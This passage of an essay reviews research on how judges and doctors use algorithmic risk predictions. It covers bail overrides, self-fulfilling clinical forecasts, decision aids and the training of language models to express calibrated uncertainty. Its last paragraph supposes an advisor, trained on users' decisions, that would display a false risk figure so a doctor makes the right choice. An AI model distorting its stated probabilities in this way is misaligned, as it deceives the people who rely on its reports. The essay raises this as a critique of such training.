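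Evidence from elections fits this explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or committed new crimes changed little.

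In the 2024 version of Albright's paper, Black defendants in Kentucky benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that most judges in a large mid-Atlantic city made worse predictions than an algorithm when they overruled it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since a strict judge will have less misconduct among released defendants simply because fewer defendants go free. To estimate what detained defendants would have done, they extrapolated from defendants whom other judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

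Judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm didn't include. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

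The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. This resembles probability neglect, since a frightening outcome seems to have outweighed a low score. But the judges may have started to believe that the next defendant was more dangerous, and court records don't show which explanation is right.

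The comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, which is what the law in that city requires. A judge who released a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant would lose his job in jail would look like a poor forecaster. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues gave more weight to more harmful kinds of misconduct, but this doesn't account for detention harming some defendants more than others. The study is convincing as a measure of predictive skill, but a judge could score badly on it and still have weighed the consequences well.

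### Self-fulfilling predictions

A hospital might check whether a score is helping by comparing its forecasts with what happens to patients, but this can be misleading because doctors' reactions to a forecast can change the outcome. In an invented example, there are 100 patients with the same serious illness, of whom 40 would die with intensive treatment and 70 without it. Four hospitals adopt a model that predicts these patients' chance of dying.

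| Hospital | Care before the model | Forecast risk of death | Care after the model | Deaths before | Deaths after | Calibrated before? | Calibrated after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treatment | 70% | No treatment | 40 | 70 | No | Yes |
| B | Treatment | 40% | No treatment | 40 | 70 | Yes | No |
| C | No treatment | 70% | No treatment | 70 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| D | No treatment | 70% | Treatment | 70 | 40 | Yes | No |

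Hospital A bought a model built on data from untreated patients elsewhere. Its doctors saw the poor odds, judged treatment futile and withheld it. The forecast was wrong when they received it, but withholding treatment made it come true. Thirty more patients died, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated in a later check.

Hospital D had the best result, but its model now looks badly calibrated because it predicted 70 deaths and only 40 occurred. If the hospital judged the model by its calibration, it might abandon a tool that was saving 30 lives. Hospital B's model is off by the same amount in the opposite direction, because its patients are dying at a higher rate than predicted. Both hospitals need to know how treatment changed before they can interpret the error.

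At Hospital C, the forecasts were accurate throughout, and doctors could have saved 30 patients by treating them. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. The proof covers a simple setting with two kinds of patient. If one forecast covered a mixture of patients, harm to some could cancel out benefit to others and leave the calibration intact.

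Calibration after deployment is therefore no evidence that decisions are good, because a risk score can be calibrated while patients die needlessly, as at Hospital A, or while the hospital misses an opportunity, as at Hospital C.

Discrimination can be just as misleading. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most. Suppose that six-month survival used to be 60% with slow-growing tumours and 40% with fast-growing ones. Without treatment, the second figure falls to 20%. The gap between the groups doubles, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. In their simulations,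 harmful policies could raise the usual measure of discrimination by more than 0.1.

The hospital's mistake closely resembles attribute substitution. The hospital needed to know who would benefit from radiotherapy, but it used the answer to an easier question, who would live longest. The example is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors already use survival scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

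Child welfare scores could have the same problem. Douglas County's score predicts removal from home, an outcome the authorities control. If a high score prompts an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, and the investigation ends in removal, the prediction will look correct in the records whether or not the child was in danger.

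## Tests of ways to keep consequences in view

Remedies are worth testing even while the substitution claim is unsettled, because people can give consequences too little weight even when a probability isn't the cause. Most researchers who have tested such remedies had another purpose, such as getting doctors to use a prediction at all, and few measured how much weight people gave to consequences.

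### Adding a recommendation

One remedy is to weigh the consequences in advance and show the resulting advice beside the probability. A university hospital in Utrecht tested predictions of nausea and vomiting after surgery, first without such advice and then with it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares the two studies. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's predicted risk on screen or to work as usual. In the second, reported in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015), the screen also recommended preventive treatment, largely following international guidelines, and the researchers compared patients before and after the change.

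| | Probability alone | Probability plus recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised by anaesthetist | Before and after |
| Patients | About 12,000 | 1,483 |
| Preventive treatment | Increased | Increased |
| Odds of nausea or vomiting, relative to usual care | 0.97 (0.87–1.10) | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |

Showing anaesthetists only the probability did change how they treated patients. Among the 10% of patients at highest risk, 52% received at least two preventive treatments when their anaesthetist saw the prediction, compared with 23% when the anaesthetist didn't. Yet patients were about as likely to feel sick in both groups. Kappen and colleagues can't tell whether the predictions were too weak, the anaesthetists still gave too little treatment to high-risk patients, or the drugs worked less well than expected.

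Anaesthetists in the trial also reported considering things the model left out, such as whether a drug might disturb a patient's heart rhythm or raise their blood sugar. This is some evidence against substitution, although it relies on their own accounts. They found it hard work to combine a percentage with such risks, especially when they usually decided by intuition, and said a recommendation would make this easier.

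The better result with a recommendation is encouraging but not conclusive, because the hospital did not randomise the second study. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its results, which might have led them to prescribe more even without the recommendation.

A judgment about consequences is also hidden in a recommendation, as it is in any threshold shared by all patients. In an invented example, a drug prevents a quarter of cases of nausea but causes a side effect in 2% of patients, who mind it twice as much as nausea. By the formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues, the drug is worth giving when the risk of nausea is above 0.02 × 2 / 0.25, or 16%. If the side effect is four times as common in people with diabetes, their threshold is 64%. A system that recommended the drug to everyone above 16% would give bad advice to diabetic patients whose risk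 was between 16% and 64%, and an anaesthetist who saw only "give the drug" would have no way of knowing why.

The 2015 paper concludes that a hospital wanting to eliminate nausea must accept using the drugs more liberally and set lower thresholds for its recommendations. Setting those thresholds means deciding how much nausea matters compared with side effects and cost, and an anaesthetist who follows the advice no longer has to think about that. This may produce better decisions than leaving each anaesthetist to weigh everything during an operation, but it doesn't keep the consequences in view.

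### Changing the form of the advice

If a recommendation discourages doctors from thinking, less definite advice might leave more of the reasoning to them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors often treat it by giving fluids, removing them with diuretics, or raising blood pressure with vasopressors, and each can do harm.

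The physicians read four to six difficult cases based on real patients and chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. Five experts had already rated every plan from 1 ("most likely harm the patient") to 7 ("most likely help the patient"), and the researchers counted the top-rated plans as optimal. Each physician received one type of advice, chosen at random, on all cases but one.

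| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, the most definite type of advice, contrary to the idea behind the experiment. Their choices were significantly better than when they were given options to avoid, but no type of advice differed significantly from no advice. A single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077).

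The recommendations were often poor, so physicians did well partly by changing them. The plans can be arranged on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and physicians often chose a plan next to the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a neighbouring plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians on the same cases. When it was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. But they also chose the recommended plan more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good.

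Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient, while a list of options took up attention they could have given to the case. One physician wrote that the AI felt like someone watching over them and judging their decision. But only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the advice made them think harder, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation.

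The model ranked plans only by the patient's estimated chance of dying in hospital, while the experts could consider anything that might help or harm the patient. Some of the physicians' changes may therefore have corrected for consequences that the model left out. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the stakes, and no group saw a risk estimate without advice.

An earlier check of the same model shows why hospitals shouldn't rely on average performance. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations had a higher estimated value overall than the original clinicians' decisions. But this advantage disappeared in cases where the plausible treatments differed widely, which are the cases where doctors most want help.

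### Showing outcomes under each action

A display could show the probability of each outcome under each available action, rather than a single risk. For the patient with a 12% risk of a clot, it would show a 12% chance of a clot without the drug. With the drug, it would show a 3% chance of a clot and a 3% chance of serious bleeding, based on the earlier figures. The doctor would still have to decide how bad each outcome was, but would see the risk of bleeding alongside the risk of a clot.

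In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of display in a study of 25 physicians who thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis. One showed an overall risk, either of death or of needing vasopressors later. The other let the physician select a treatment plan and see what had happened to similar past patients who received it.

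Simply mentioning a plan made more physicians consider it. For a patient called Richard, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw a display that mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 then gave them. Physicians who already had two plans in mind sometimes used the difference in outcomes to choose between them.

These displays can also encourage a new kind of substitution, in which physicians treat the one outcome shown as the only one that matters. When the estimated risk of death was the same under several plans, one physician concluded, "It sounds like you could have done anything here". That is true only if death is the only consequence that matters, and the physicians disagreed about this. One said that if patients don't live, "none of those other things matter", while another thought more about how to get them off vasopressors. Others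 wanted to see the risk of needing a breathing tube. Showing several outcomes would reduce this problem but make the display harder to read.

The more serious problem is that the figures for each plan may not reflect the plan's effect. They came from the 100 most similar patients in past records, and doctors had chosen those patients' treatments for reasons the records may not contain. In a made-up example, 30 of the 100 received a second vasopressor and 12 of them died (40%), while 14 of the other 70 died (20%). Doctors may have given the drug to the patients who looked worst at the bedside. If 18 of those 30 would have died without it, the drug saved six lives, even though it appears to double the risk of death.

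A doctor who interprets the figures as effects of treatment has to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Enough similar patients must also have received each plan. The display gave no recommendation for plans that fewer than ten of the 100 patients had received, and physicians were often frustrated by the lack of data on the plans that interested them.

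For two of the patients, giving neither fluids nor vasopressors had the most favourable figures, and many physicians rejected that option. This result would be expected if the untreated patients in the records had been less ill. But physicians can also be persuaded by a misleading figure. One physician, surprised that stopping both treatments had the best outcome, came up with a medical explanation and made it part of the plan. Randomised trials give better estimates of a treatment's effect, but there are few for patients as complicated as these.

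The researchers studied how physicians reasoned but did not test whether their decisions improved. The study therefore provides some evidence about how people come to think of the outcomes of each action, but not about whether they weigh those outcomes well.

### Asking people what matters to them

Patient decision aids combine the probabilities with questions about what patients value. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, an aid at a minimum makes the decision explicit, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out how they feel about them. For example, an aid might show the figures for clots and bleeding, then ask patients how much they would mind each.

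The review covers 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. *The Meaning of Screening* summarises its main results. Decision aids raised patients' knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made them nearly twice as likely to perceive risks accurately (risk ratio 1.94). Aids that included an exercise to clarify patients' values also made them more likely to choose in line with those values. The reviewers found no evidence that aids increased anxiety or regret. Jenkins adds in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that consultations did not become much longer.

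The effects on knowledge and perceived risk show that patients were better informed. The effect on whether choices matched patients' values is more relevant to substitution, because that match should be less common among people who decide by likelihood alone. This effect is the best evidence that people can receive probabilities and still decide according to consequences. However, the trials compared aids with usual care, so they don't show what would have happened if patients had received the probabilities without the questions. The Cochrane reviewers also couldn't tell from 161 of the trial reports whether participants and staff knew who had received an aid. That knowledge could have influenced patients' answers.

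Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues studied one such exercise in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024). Conjoint analysis asks people to compare hypothetical options that differ in several ways, and uses their answers to estimate how much each feature matters to them. People who did the exercise made choices that matched their values better, but they didn't feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. People's impressions of how they decided are therefore a poor test of whether a remedy works, and perhaps of whether substitution has occurred.

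The number of people who choose an option can be equally uninformative. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which pools results from earlier reviews, finds that decision aids greatly improved knowledge about cancer screening but did not significantly change how many people were screened. That number would also stay the same if 20 people who had planned to be screened decided against it and 20 others decided in favour, even if all 40 had made a better choice.

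*Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making*, a review about the care of newborn babies, reports that the aids have modest benefits, but that staff use them infrequently and often hand them over without explanation or time for questions. Research on gambles also suggests that people construct their preferences while answering, so different questions might lead a patient to different values. Judges and ministers face a further problem, because the people who bear the consequences are usually not the ones answering the questions.

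### Choosing the threshold first

A doctor who sees 12% and would rather not prescribe can easily decide that the threshold should be 15%. To prevent this, the doctor and patient could set the threshold before seeing the probability, by agreeing how much worse it is to miss a clot than to treat needlessly. If they think it is three times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If they think it is nine times as bad, it is 10%. They would write the threshold down and then compare the prediction with it.

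A hospital can do the same for a whole group of patients. Kappen and colleagues advise researchers to consider a decision analysis before testing a prediction model on patients. The analysis combines the model's accuracy, the effects and side effects of treatment, and assumptions about how patients and clinicians weigh false alarms against missed cases. It produces thresholds for starting or withholding treatment and an estimate of whether the model is likely to help. They drew this advice from their studies, which did not test whether doctors decide better when they choose thresholds first.

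The thresholds doctors state may be unreliable. In the Cleveland Clinic study of clots, physicians said that high risk began at 5% but behaved as if it began at 0.55%, and their answers to two questions about the threshold were unrelated. A doctor who writes down 5% may be making a guess shaped by the wording of the question. Asking about the consequences and calculating the threshold from the answers might help, but those answers could also depend on wording.

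Choosing a threshold early also makes it harder for a doctor to use what they learn later. If the patient mentions a bleeding ulcer after the doctor has written down 10%, the threshold should rise. A rule that allowed no changes would force the doctor to neglect the consequences, which it was meant to prevent. Since allowing any change would offer little protection, a reasonable compromise is to let the doctor change the threshold only for a stated reason that concerns the consequences.

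A fairly simple randomised test would give all the doctors the same probability, but have one group set a threshold before seeing it and another group afterwards, with high stakes in some cases and low stakes in others. If setting the threshold first helps, the first group's decisions should depend more on the stakes. A third group that never set a threshold would show whether merely asking about consequences has the same effect.

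### Training the advisor on users' decisions

The remaining remedy changes the AI instead of the display. Developers could train a language model to say whatever helps its users most by rewarding it when they decide well. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from this idea. In its theory, a person reads a text written by the model, later faces a related question, estimates the probability of each answer, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Ideally, the model's reward would depend on the person's actual loss.

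Real losses are hard to collect, and a developer would have to trace each one back to a particular text. Band and colleagues therefore reward the quality of the reader's forecast:

reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the correct answer)

If a doctor reads the model's note and gives the correct diagnosis a 60% chance, the model's reward is −0.51; if the doctor gives it a 20% chance, the reward is −1.61. This score is strictly proper, so the model earns its highest expected reward when its text leads readers to the true probabilities. The model is "linguistically calibrated" when readers' forecasts are calibrated, whether it uses numbers, phrases or both.

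The training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many answers to the same request, and another model summarises them in one paragraph that states how confident to be in each claim. For example, if 90% of the answers name one band as the performer of a song, the summary expresses about 90% confidence in that claim. The first model then learns to write such paragraphs directly. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards paragraphs that help a program, standing in for a human reader, make good forecasts.

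Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on trivia questions. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of models trained only to be accurate, and accuracy was similar or better. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to scientific and biomedical questions. But readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and they only made forecasts, without choosing actions that had consequences. Like the Brier score, the training reward gives no extra weight to questions where more is at stake, so people still have to weigh the consequences themselves.

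Later work deals more directly with decisions, mainly by studying how models make them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists linguistic calibration among several ways to train a model to state its uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that uncertainty estimates are useful only when connected to a decision, such as whether to ask for help. However, according to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers rarely test whether models act on their stated confidence when the payoffs change.

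Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, ran such a test on six small models. In one case, a student is at risk of dropping out. Needless support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when the probability of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. The researchers asked each model for a probability, then changed the costs and the wording while keeping the evidence the same. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Their probabilities also shifted by about 16 to 24 percentage points when costs appeared, after allowing for random variation, even though costs are not evidence of what will happen.

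Training on worked examples reduced the contradictions to under 2% in three of the models, at least when the costs came in a familiar form. Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some cases. The correct response in those cases was to give the probability, name what was missing and decline to choose. Before training, models that answered directly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, one model did so in 85% of cases and the other five in at least 93%.

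This last skill could be the most useful for a human decision-maker. An advisor that replied "12%, but I can't recommend the drug until you tell me how serious a bleed would be" would prompt the doctor to consider the consequences while making the decision. Yamin and colleagues tested only models, so it is unknown whether doctors would answer carefully or type any number to get a recommendation.

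Any advisor that offers more than a probability needs a source for the values it uses. If the developer assumes them, they are as hidden as the threshold behind a recommendation. If users are asked for them, the difficulty is the same as with decision aids, because the answers may depend on the questions. The system could infer them from past choices, but a choice reflects both beliefs and values. If a doctor has been neglecting the risk of bleeding, a system that learned from the doctor's prescriptions would give little weight to bleeding, and its advice would continue to neglect that risk.

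Rewarding good decisions directly could also distort the probabilities. Suppose a doctor gives the drug only to patients whose risk is above 20%, but one patient lives three hours from a hospital and should have it at anything above 10%. If that patient's risk is 12%, a system rewarded for the right decision would do best to display 21%. As with the prospect-theory correction, the doctor would make the right choice because of a false belief. Band and colleagues' reward doesn't encourage this, since it is highest when the reader's forecast is true. For the same reason, it doesn't reward the system for helping the doctor notice that the 20% threshold is wrong for this patient.
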